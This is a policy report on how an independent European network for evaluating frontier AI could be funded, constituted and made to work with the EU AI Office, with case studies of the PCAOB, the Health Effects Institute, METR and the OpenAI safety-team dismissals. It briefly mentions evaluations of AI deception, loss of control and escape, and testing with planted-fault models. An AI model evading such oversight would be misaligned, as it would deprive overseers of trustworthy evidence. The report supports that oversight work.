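The best working example of a compulsory industry fee is the one that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American regulator of auditors. Congress created the board in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Each year the board proposes a budget, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government's financial markets regulator, approves it. The board then divides most of the cost among listed companies, roughly in proportion to their market value, and among brokers. An auditor generally may not sign a clean opinion on the accounts of a company that has not paid, so almost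 every company pays.

No single company can punish the board by withholding money, and industry funding has not stopped the board from publishing unwelcome findings. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, though this is not the failure rate for audits in general, because they deliberately choose many risky ones.

Compulsory fees give politicians more leverage. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the Commission. The provision was removed in the Senate, but the Commission then approved a 2026 budget of about $362 million, about 9% less than the year before.

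The board is also only a partial precedent, because its fees pay for the people who inspect auditors, while companies still choose and pay their own auditors. It shows that a regulator can collect money from a whole industry. The evidence for assigning testers independently comes from the Gujarat trial.

American drug companies have paid much of the cost of reviewing new medicines since 1992. Kalkar and colleagues use this example to argue that companies should pay for checks on the products they profit from. One drawback is that Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the industry negotiates targets for the speed of reviews before each renewal. AI companies could similarly demand faster evaluations in return for their money.

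Europe has a closer model in the Digital Services Act, which makes very large online platforms pay for their own supervision. The fee cannot exceed 0.05% of a provider's worldwide annual net income. This would work badly for AI, because a developer that spends heavily and reports a loss would pay nothing. A fee based on revenue or training computation would be better. The law also has to specify the method carefully. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its calculation in the wrong kind of legal act. The court kept the fees in place for up to a year while the Commission corrected this.

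An equivalent levy on providers of high-impact models would probably require an amendment to the AI Act, so a network could not count on this money in its first years.

### Philanthropy and endowments

Donors can move faster than governments. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported in January on the launch of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of frontier AI. It had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff and two years of work. METR received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings together large donors.

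Philanthropic donors can lose interest without giving a reason, and they may have financial ties to the AI industry. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind the foundation Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic. A network should therefore publish its donors' names and their financial interests in AI companies, and refuse gifts tied to a particular finding.

An endowment is much safer because the donor gives the money once and cannot take it back, but it is very expensive. If a fund can safely spend 4% of its value each year, it needs €500 million to produce €20 million annually, and €50 million to produce even €2 million.

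Meta chose a cheaper version for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years. Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still depends on Meta to refill the trust. A company has little power over such a body just after paying, but its power grows as the money runs down.

### Two designs for a pooled fund

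A pooled fund collects money from many companies and pays the evaluators, so that no evaluator depends on the company it tests. Both the Federation of American Scientists and Kalkar et al. propose such a fund, but they differ on whether companies would have to join.

The Federation's September 2026 proposal would create an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse under the American government. AI companies could opt in by paying fees. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms, help new ones start, and assign an accredited auditor to each audit. The proposal relies on private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

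Because membership would be voluntary, Congress could probably create the clearinghouse without a long fight over a new levy. But companies with something to hide would be the least likely to join, and a member could leave after a bad report. Membership would need some benefit that companies would not want to lose, such as the right to sell to the government.

Under the design by Kalkar and colleagues, the law would oblige companies to pay in advance, on a sliding scale. One body would approve evaluators. A fund administrator would sit under that body but have separate governors, and neither companies nor evaluators could take part in running it. The money would go into five accounts:

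- evaluations of companies' systems
- a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents
- shared methods, training and help for new evaluators
- public reporting of combined findings
- administration, security and appeals

For each evaluation, qualified organisations would submit a plan. A committee would first reject organisations that lacked the necessary skill or security, then compare the prices of the rest. Companies could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not propose a replacement. The administrator would pay the evaluator in stages as it completed the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

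This is the better design, since companies could not opt out and the evaluator would have no reason to please them. It also resembles what worked in Gujarat, except that evaluators would compete on price, which could lead them to do less thorough work. Its weakness is that it depends entirely on one administrator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends a nonprofit administrator and cites the AI Safety Fund, an industry-financed fund that the independent Meridian Institute initially ran. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind that fund, later took over its management. A pooled fund for AI should have rules that prevent the companies paying into it from taking over its management.

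A network could compete for money from such a fund to run individual evaluations, or receive a fixed share for public work that no client orders, such as forecasting and repeat tests. The fixed share would suit it better, because a network that relied on assignments for income would have little time for its own questions.

### The Health Effects Institute

For more than 45 years, the Health Effects Institute has taken money from both a regulator and the industry it regulates. The Environmental Protection Agency and American carmakers set it up in 1980, when they disagreed about how harmful exhaust fumes were and neither trusted the other's research. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, a former Watergate special prosecutor.

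An independent board governs the institute. The Research Committee chooses which studies to fund and oversees them. A separate Review Committee, which has no part in choosing the studies, examines the results and publishes a commentary with each report.

The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* says that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the worldwide vehicle industry typically provide balanced funding, and lists 24 vehicle and engine companies. Having so many contributors limits the power of each. If five frontier AI developers equally split half of a foresight and evaluation network's budget, each would supply 10% of the total. If contributions were voluntary, a developer could do real damage to the network by leaving.

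The institute's most famous test came from a dispute over fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. The Harvard Six Cities Study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. A much larger American Cancer Society study of about 552,000 people found a 17% difference between the most and least polluted of 50 cities. In 1997 the agency used both studies to support new limits on fine particles. Critics in industry and Congress demanded the underlying data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

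Harvard and the Cancer Society asked the institute to reanalyse the data. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes the procedure:

1. The board appointed an expert panel to oversee the work. An advisory group of scientists and interested parties suggested questions.
2. The panel held a competition and selected a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.
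3. The team checked a sample of the original records, then tried to reproduce the published results with the same data and methods.
4. It next tried different methods and added factors that the original researchers had left out.
5. A special panel of the Review Committee examined the findings. The institute published its commentary alongside a reply from the original researchers.

The team found a few coding errors, but correcting them barely changed the results. For the Six Cities Study, it calculated a relative risk of 1.28, compared with the original 1.26. A relative risk of 1.28 means the death rate was 28% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. For the Cancer Society study, the team calculated 1.18, compared with the original 1.17.

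In the further tests, the link between particles and deaths weakened when the team allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities. The effect of particles seemed stronger among people who had not finished high school. Sulphur dioxide was also associated with higher mortality. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

Carmakers had paid about half the institute's budget, and many in industry would have welcomed a refutation. The institute still confirmed the main result, and it also published complications that were awkward for the agency. It had examined private data on behalf of people who could not see it, and readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic have no one doing this for them. The dispute continued, and in 2018 the agency itself proposed to restrict its use of studies whose raw data were not public.

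This is one success, and the conditions favoured it. The owners of the data asked for the review, and the team had about two years. An AI network would often have to examine an unwilling company's model within weeks. The institute's two main funders also wanted different answers, so each had a reason to resist pressure from the other. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals may want the same answer as those companies, and splitting the cost between government and industry would then protect the network much less.

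### An illustrative budget of €20 million

A network with a budget of €20 million a year might spend €9 million on 60 staff, at an average total cost of €150,000 each, €4 million on computing, and €4 million on work by member universities and other evaluators. That would leave €1 million for forecasting and €2 million for security, legal advice and administration.

The network could decide that no source may provide more than 40% of its income. The reserve it needs is then

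reserve = years of cover × largest share × yearly budget

Two years of cover would require 2 × 0.4 × €20 million = €16 million. The table shows one possible mix of funding sources and what would happen if each one stopped while spending stayed the same.

| Source | Yearly income | Income left without it | Time a €16 million reserve fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core public grant | €8 million | €12 million | 2 years |
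| Compulsory company fees | €6 million | €14 million | 2 years 8 months |
| Philanthropy | €4 million | €16 million | 4 years |
| Research grants | €2 million | €18 million | 8 years |

A two-year reserve gives a network time to find another funder, or to shrink without abandoning tests halfway. It also means a funder cannot force a quick change to a report by threatening to cut off the money.

A hostile government might cancel the core grant and repeal the compulsory fee in the same year. The network would then lose €14 million, and its reserve would last only about 14 months. The 40% limit should therefore apply to the combined funding from all sources under the same control, not just to each payment. To separate control in this example, the core grant might come from several national governments and the fee from EU law.

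A new network that saved €1 million a year would need 16 years to build such a reserve, so the founders would have to provide the €16 million at the start. With the first year's costs, the total would be €36 million. Foundations may be best placed to provide this, since a single large gift suits them better than a permanent commitment.

Published figures for other bodies suggest what €20 million a year could achieve:

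| Body | Published figure |
|---|---|
| US audit regulator | Budget of about $362 million for 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year |
| Health Effects Institute | Spending of $15.7 million in the year to June 2025 |
| AVERI | Target of $13 million for two years |

The network would be somewhat larger than the Health Effects Institute. The institute's finances also show why the network would need a reserve. At the end of June 2025, the institute had $2.1 million in net assets without donor restrictions, enough for about seven weeks of spending.

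The network would have about a quarter of the British institute's budget, so it could not test every frontier model to the same depth. A level 2 evaluation of one company costs $1 million or more, so the €4 million for outside work would pay for perhaps four a year, if the network spent nothing on its member universities.

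## How should it be constituted so that it stays independent?

A network with several funders can still lose its independence through its people, its access to companies or its legal form. It needs separate protections against AI companies, governments and the shared assumptions of a small circle of evaluators. In Europe, the best form is probably a nonprofit foundation with a charter that prevents any one government, company or donor from choosing most of its board.

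### Independence from companies

A company can influence evaluators without paying them a fee. It may employ their friends, offer them jobs or decide whether to give them access again next year. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Neither condition would rule out an evaluator with a close friend at the company or a pending job offer from it.

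The main public dispute about such ties concerns METR, which has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to dismiss to be a meaningful check on it. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would normally have a conflict of interest in auditing it. METR also accepts free tokens, or units of model use, which are the main product AI companies sell. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic could also ask METR to leave, which a bank cannot do to its government supervisor.

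METR has disclosed much of this itself. In a report that Gyges quotes, it noted that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those companies' staff. On its website, METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its assessments. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it acknowledges using a significant number of free tokens.

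Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, also reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models.

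METR once claimed less for its role than some of its supporters do now. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its early work with companies as informal pilots and said that it did not yet have formal arrangements for access. Anthropic went much further in 2026 by pledging continuing access, but no law requires it to keep that pledge.

The most serious of these criticisms is that developers can revoke METR's access. METR could hire more people, and its public criticism of Anthropic's wording counts against the charge of friendship. But if an evaluator withheld criticism to keep its access, readers could not tell.

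Donations raise a similar problem. In its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves. But a damaging report on either company could still make its employees poorer and less inclined to give.

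A developer's competitors can also have an interest in the result of its assessment. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and that OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor the following year. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the assessment for that reason alone.

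Science and medicine already have suitable rules for conflicts of interest. The journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months, so an author cannot remove a conflict simply by resigning before submitting a paper. When American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. A network could adopt both rules and treat talks about a future job like an existing job. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) includes a useful minimum rule that anyone with a financial interest in a company stays out of that company's evaluation.

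### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on company employees who can explain the records. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety team members in autumn 2026 showed how vulnerable such employees can be. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

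When news of the dismissals broke on 1 October, OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the breach. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* quotes a 9 October statement in which the company alleged a "significant breach of trust".

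The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied both leaking concerns about a new model to the press and any foul play in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or narrowing its access.

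OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. It continued to work with METR, and Mowshowitz dates their new agreement to 16 November. But a dismissal can discourage other employees even when the company had good grounds for it, because they don't know what is allowed.

A network's contract with each company could set clearer limits on what employees may tell evaluators. It would name the employees who may speak, list the subjects they may discuss, and name someone to settle doubtful cases quickly. The company would promise not to punish anyone for answering within those limits, though it could still discipline someone who passed on unrelated secrets.

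The network would have to be equally careful with what it learned. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they use codenames for it. A company that trusts these precautions has less reason to police what its employees say.

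### Independence from government

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, formed its board and appointed its director. The office published about 750 reports over 23 years, and by the end cost about $22 million a year.

Republicans won control of both houses in November 1994 and promised to cut spending, including Congress's own. Critics called the office slow, with some basis, since many of its reports had taken well over a year. They also said that it duplicated others' work, and some Republicans suspected it of political bias. Congress stopped funding the office, and it closed on 29 September 1995, though it still exists on paper because Congress never repealed the law that created it. Congress was the office's only client and its main source of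 money, so its carefully balanced board could not save it.

The Stanford Internet Observatory had a different kind of protection: it was part of a wealthy private university. Its researchers studied the abuse of social media, including false claims about elections. Conservative groups sued, accusing them of helping the government censor lawful speech, and a Republican-led House committee demanded their records. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding down the observatory, that several leading staff had left or were leaving, and that the university had spent millions of dollars on legal defence.

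Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory. It said work on child safety and other harms would continue under new leadership, and the founding grants were about to run out. The expiring grants and the litigation probably both contributed. A university has many other interests to protect and may reasonably decide that one small research group isn't worth years of litigation.

Friendlier governments can gain influence too. METR lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office. So when METR agreed to review the British institute's July incident, it agreed to judge one of its funders. Its review can still have value, but a network should assign such cases to people whose pay does not depend on the institution under review.

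### The United Nations panel's compromise

The governments that created the UN's scientific panel on AI tried to protect it from companies, the UN's own agencies and themselves. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be protected from large technology companies, yet four of its 40 experts work mainly for such companies in the United States.

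Member states limited the UN's role to administrative and logistical support, partly because its agencies compete for money and for authority over AI. They could not agree on detailed operating principles, so the founding resolution did not settle how the panel would make its rules of procedure. In the UN's climate panel, a plenary of all member governments decides such rules. Governments also help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. This gives them a stake in the result, but an assessment takes six or seven years.

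The AI panel reports every year and can publish short briefs in between, which receive less scientific review. Its independence has not persuaded every government to support it. When the General Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two voted against, including the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested giving governments a larger but more clearly limited role. The UN would propose a committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government, and a council of 40 member states would approve the list. The experts would draft an annual report. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the text would need a two-thirds majority. Morse, Trager and Lall argue that governments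 are more likely to use a report they have had a chance to influence.

Recording objections in footnotes would suit an evaluation network well, since readers could see them alongside the findings. A vote on the text would be unsuitable because, while governments may reasonably negotiate over how serious a risk is, a two-thirds majority should not be able to change a model's reported success rate in a test.

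### Independence from a single school of thought

Evaluators who are free of companies and governments can still make the same mistakes as one another if they share the same teachers, funders and assumptions. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, looked at the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum and found the same names recurring on boards and elsewhere. With a few exceptions, he places the organisations in a wider group that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members see advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

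Donors from that movement paid for AI safety research when few others would, so the overlap does not show bad faith. It does mean that agreement among these evaluators is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose n evaluators each estimate a risk, and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging their estimates then reduces error only as much as averaging this number of independent estimates:

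effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Twelve evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, they are still equivalent to fewer than four. Nobody has measured the real correlation among AI evaluators, but for a panel of this size, reducing the correlation would usually help more than adding members who think alike.

Shared assumptions matter more where there is no settled method to correct them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, warns that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing". Companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Evaluators therefore have to rely heavily on judgement, which depends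 partly on what they expected to find.

A network should not screen members for their beliefs, because excluding everyone who fears catastrophe would impose a school of thought, as would admitting only those people. It could instead recruit from fields with other ways of thinking, such as accident investigation, epidemiology and labour law, and limit how many members depend on the same main funder. It could also pay a small team to make the best case against each major finding, and publish the result. Morse and colleagues propose a similar norm, that the UN's annual report include every credible position on a disputed question.

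### Four legal forms

The table describes typical arrangements, though national law and an organisation's own statutes can change the details.

| Form | Who can abolish it | Who appoints its head | Who can sue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| University consortium | The member universities, by leaving | Usually the lead university | Anyone with a civil claim, usually against the university that employs the staff |
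| Nonprofit foundation | Its board, or a court or public supervisor on legal grounds | Its board | Anyone with a civil claim, for example for defamation or breach of contract |
| Statutory body, such as an EU agency | The legislature, which can also cut its budget | Usually a management board of government and Commission representatives | People and companies affected by its decisions, in administrative or EU courts |
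| European research infrastructure | Its member countries; the Commission can also withdraw its status after a serious breach | An assembly of its member countries | Member countries in the EU's Court of Justice; most others in national courts |

A university consortium is the quickest option to set up, because the universities already have staff, computers and ethics committees and need only sign an agreement. But as the Stanford case shows, the network's survival would depend on how much trouble its host would tolerate.

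A statutory body could have a legal right of access to models, which no private organisation can give itself. Abolishing an EU agency takes a new law, so an agency is much safer than a group that depends on one minister. Its budget is less safe. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by withdrawing the funding. Government representatives would also usually choose an agency's director.

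In 2009 the EU created a legal form, the European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC), for scientific facilities that several countries share. The European Social Survey, which surveys attitudes across the continent, has used it since 2013. No single country controls an ERIC, and every EU member state recognises it as a legal entity, which makes it easier to hire and buy equipment across borders. But only countries and intergovernmental organisations can be members, so universities and civil society groups would have no votes of their own in the assembly that appoints the director.

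A foundation avoids that problem. It can own the network's reserve, employ the evaluators and sign contracts with companies, and no minister or university president can close it with a single decision. But a board that chooses its own successors may slowly fill with people who agree with one another. Several outside bodies should therefore nominate directors, without being able to dismiss them. If nine directors serve six-year terms and three seats open every two years, someone who controlled every new appointment would still need two rounds to gain a majority.

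A foundation would also have to face lawsuits alone. A developer might sue over a critical report, and even a weak case could use up much of the reserve. A 2024 EU directive gives some protection in cross-border civil cases by allowing courts to make an early dismissal of manifestly unfounded claims against public participation and make the claimant pay the costs. Member states had until May 2026 to write it into national law. The network would still need insurance and a legal defence fund.

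The EU could later name the foundation in law and give it rights of access, which are the main advantage of a statutory body. The foundation's charter would still govern appointments, so governments would not choose the director.

### Membership rules and the Scientific Panel

The EU's Scientific Panel is a useful model because its rules are public and detailed. Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2025/454, experts apply through an open call with published criteria. The Commission must try to appoint between one and three nationals of each of the 30 countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, if suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of the experts must come from those countries, which leaves at most 12 of the 60 places for experts from elsewhere, including Britain and the United States. Qualified applicants who are not appointed go on a reserve list so that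 the Commission can fill vacancies quickly.

During their term, Panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that others might reasonably see as compromising, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and update the declaration when something changes. The secretariat publishes these declarations along with members' CVs.

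The regulation sets no cooling-off period, however. An expert could leave an AI company and join the Panel the next working day, or do the reverse at the end of the term, though they might have to declare the old job. A network could require two years between working for a company and leading an evaluation of it, and one year between leading an evaluation and taking a job at that company. Recent employees could still help with narrow technical tasks, as Brundage and colleagues propose. The network should pay departing lead evaluators part of their salary during that year, or only wealthy people could afford the job.

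The Panel has much weaker protection from government. Its members recommend a chair and vice-chair, but the Commission appoints them and need not follow the recommendation. The Commission also chooses who works on each task, after consulting the chair. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre supply the secretariat, which identifies and manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the rules of procedure. Members' terms are renewable, so an expert who wants a second term has a reason not to annoy the Commission. No published case shows a member holding back for this reason, and close supervision makes some sense for a panel that advises a regulator. An independent network should instead give members a single term of four or five years and let them elect their own chair.

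Pay also affects independence. The Panel's experts work unpaid on anything they start themselves, which favours the AI Office's priorities. A network could pay the same daily rate for any task its members approve. If 30 members each worked 20 days a year at €600 a day, this would cost €360,000, less than 2% of a €20 million budget.

Those 30 members might include 12 academics, nine technical experts who work outside universities and nine people from civil society, so that no group has a majority. They would choose the network's topics and approve its methods, but they should not vote on the results of an evaluation, which belong to the people who carried it out. Someone without a stake in the case should decide on recusals, because people are poor judges of their own conflicts of interest.

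### Why civil society members need money and staff

Reserving seats for civil society achieves little if nobody fills them. The Commission stopped accepting applications for the AI Act's Advisory Forum in September 2025. Seven months later, it had announced neither the members nor a first meeting. Thirty organisations and five individual researchers complained to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, in a letter on 29 April 2026. The signatories included Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026).

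The signatories wrote that the AI Office had not given them enough information despite several requests. Officials were already discussing prohibited uses of AI, the classification of high-risk systems and duties to protect fundamental rights, mostly between the Office and the European AI Board. Outsiders could contribute only if they had established contacts, knew the institutions well and were close to Brussels. The signatories welcomed the occasional consultations but wanted a regular and more representative channel.

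The Commission appointed the Forum's members on 1 June, 33 days after the letter. It is unclear whether the letter sped up the decision. The signatories had hoped that the Forum could advise on changes to the AI Act, but the amendments came in July, so the Forum had a few weeks at most to do so.

Delay is harder on a small charity than on a large company. The signatories explained that civil society groups and many academics have limited and uncertain funding, so they need predictable dates to raise money and keep staff available. A technology company can send someone from a permanent policy team, but a disability organisation with four employees would lose an eighth of its staff time by freeing one person for half the week, and that person might need months to learn how model evaluations work.

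A network should pay organisations for staff time as well as travel. Nine grants of €50,000, each enough for roughly a half-time specialist, would cost €450,000 a year. Each grant should run for the member's full term, because a group that has to reapply every year may hesitate to criticise the secretariat. Small groups could also share a technical adviser, whom they should choose themselves.

### Clauses for a founding charter

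The founders should agree on the charter before they appoint anyone, and make it hard to amend, for instance by requiring the board to approve any change by a two-thirds majority in two votes at least six months apart.

| Clause | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| The charter contains the rules of procedure and the conflict rules from the first day. | Governments set up the UN panel without agreeing how it would make its rules. |
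| No outside body nominates more than two of the nine directors, and none can dismiss a director. | The Commission appoints the Scientific Panel's chair and can decline to reappoint its members. |
| The network serves several institutions and the public, and none of them may be both its only client and its main funder. | Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by ending one budget line. |
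| The foundation employs its own staff, insures them and pays for their legal defence. | Lawsuits and investigations put pressure on Stanford to give up a small research group. |
| If the network closes, named universities in at least two countries receive its tests, forecasts and records. | Abolition can also scatter the evidence that others need to continue the work. |
| Evaluators declare jobs, job talks, payments and close personal ties from the past four years, including ties to competitors. | AEF-1 asks about simultaneous employment, so a recent job or a pending offer can go unrecorded. |
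| The network announces within seven days when a company ends or narrows its access, and publishes the company's reason. | METR works inside companies that can ask it to leave. |
| Every access contract names the employees who may speak to evaluators and forbids punishing them for doing so. | OpenAI and its former researchers disagree about whether talking to METR led to a dismissal. |
| No more than a quarter of members may depend on the same main funder, and any member may publish a dissent with a report. | Many evaluators share donors, colleagues and assumptions. |
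| If a nominating body leaves a seat empty for 90 days, the other members fill it from a reserve list. | The Advisory Forum had no members for more than eight months after applications closed. |
| Civil society members receive grants for staff time, fixed for their whole term. | Small organisations cannot take part in long technical work without money they can plan around. |

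## How could it work with an AI office without repeating the office's work?

The network and the AI office should tell each other what they plan to test and share many of their tools, but reach their conclusions separately. Some repetition is worthwhile because a second test can catch dangers the first one missed. Repetition is wasteful when the second test would make the same mistakes, or when nobody knew about the first.

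### When a second test is worth the money

Duplication means doing the same work twice and learning nothing new. If the AI Office and the network both ask a company for the same incident records, its staff have to answer twice, and the second answer adds no evidence. Replication means repeating work on purpose to find out whether a result holds.

Suppose two tests each miss 20% of dangerous models. If m is the share that each test misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

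m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation between errors | Dangerous models that both tests miss | Extra models the second test catches, out of 100 dangerous ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 0 |

These numbers can help a network decide whether to repeat a test. Suppose that 2% of models are dangerous and that a second evaluation costs $300,000. If its errors are independent of the first evaluation's, it has a 0.32% chance of catching a danger that the first one missed, so it is worth buying if catching that danger would prevent more than about $94 million in harm. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that threshold rises to about $188 million. If the errors are identical, the second evaluation would catch nothing new, so it isn't worth buying at any level of harm.

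This calculation leaves out false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models, and the errors are independent, almost 10% of safe models will be flagged by at least one test. When the tests disagree, officials should therefore investigate further before they treat the model as dangerous.

The two bodies could estimate the correlation by running both tests on models with planted faults. Suppose each test misses 10 of 50 such models. If the tests were independent, they would have about two misses in common, so six in common would mean a correlation of about 0.5. This estimate is rough because 50 is a small sample and real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

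A second test is most useful when its method, staff and data all differ from the first's. Two sets of hacking puzzles drawn from the same public competitions and run by former colleagues would probably miss many of the same models. Pairing one set of puzzles with a study of what agents did in real use, run by people trained in a different field, would leave fewer shared blind spots. An exact rerun is still useful when someone suspects a coding error, and it usually costs much less than a new test.

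### Four ways of working together

A policy brief from Oxford offers a way to decide how closely two bodies should work on a task. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, consider the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute, and describe four levels of engagement:

- Collaboration: staff from both bodies solve a problem together. This suits urgent problems that neither can solve alone and that involve little sensitive information.
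- Coordination: each body adapts its work to the other's, so that their results are compatible and they avoid unnecessary duplication. It works well when one of them has a special skill.
- Communication: the bodies share information, but neither expects the other to change its plans.
- Separation: they work apart because the information is sensitive, cooperation would cost too much, or their priorities differ.

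Thurnherr and colleagues recommend collaborating on standards and international negotiations, coordinating on evaluations, and communicating about risks and incidents. They think exploratory research on future trends may be better done separately. When they wrote, in March 2025, the British institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none. They suggested the institute might lead research into new testing methods while the Office worked on standardising evaluations and fitting them into regulation.

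The brief lists ideas but does not study what has worked. For most tasks it suggests options at all four levels, so officials still have to choose. It also concerns two government bodies, neither of which is responsible for checking the other. An independent network would sometimes have to say that the AI Office was wrong, which is a further reason for separation. With that reason added, the framework can be used to sort the network's main tasks.

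**Research on methods** suits collaboration because skilled people are scarce and most of the work is not secret. The network and the AI office could jointly build software for running tests and agree on how to report uncertainty. They should still write their test questions separately, or their errors will become more alike.

The network and the Office need to coordinate how they plan and run tests. The network could test models or risks that the Office has no time for, or use a different method on those the Office is already testing. Tests that need secret biological information or unreleased models should usually stay separate for security reasons.

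The two teams should start **interpreting results** separately, each writing down its conclusion before reading the other's, and then compare notes. Thurnherr and colleagues list duplicate interpretations as a way to learn more when the methods are uncertain. Most tests for deception or loss of control use uncertain methods.

**Forecasting** should be separate for the same reason. Officials could suggest questions but should see the forecasts only when the network publishes them, so that nobody can press forecasters to make a policy look successful.

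When reporting incidents, the Office and the network need to communicate regularly and use the same definitions. If the Office counts an attempted break-in as an incident and the network counts only successful ones, they could publish very different totals for the same month.

Officials should **set the limits on acceptable risk**. The network should not negotiate these limits with them, because it would then find it awkward to report that a limit was too high.

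### Who leads and who stays out

Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators' findings should be "evidence, not verdicts", and that regulators and courts should use them to decide what happens. They would also separate the people who make rules from those who apply them, and would not let the latter police themselves. The AI Office does not fit this scheme neatly, because the Commission issues guidelines on the AI Act, evaluates models and imposes fines. An outside body that can repeat the Office's tests partly offsets that concentration of power.

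The table applies these principles to the EU. "Stays out" means taking no part in the decision or the analysis, though anyone can still submit evidence.

| Function | Leads | Supports | Stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding requests for information | AI Office | Scientific Panel, which can propose requests | Network |
| Fines | AI Office | Scientific Panel, on technical facts only | Network and Advisory Forum |
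| Classifying high-impact models | AI Office | Scientific Panel advises; network supplies test results | The developer, except to contest the decision |
| Research on methods | Network | AI Office, Scientific Panel and British institute | Developers whose models will take the tests |
| Replication | Network | AI Office, which supplies settings and records | The team that ran the original test |
| Foresight | Network | Scientific Panel and European AI Board suggest questions | Anyone who wants to edit a forecast |
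| Incident analysis | AI Office for the legal case; network for wider lessons | National authorities and Scientific Panel | Any body whose own test caused the incident |
| Public reporting | Each body, for its own findings | Advisory Forum comments | Each body, from editing the other's report |

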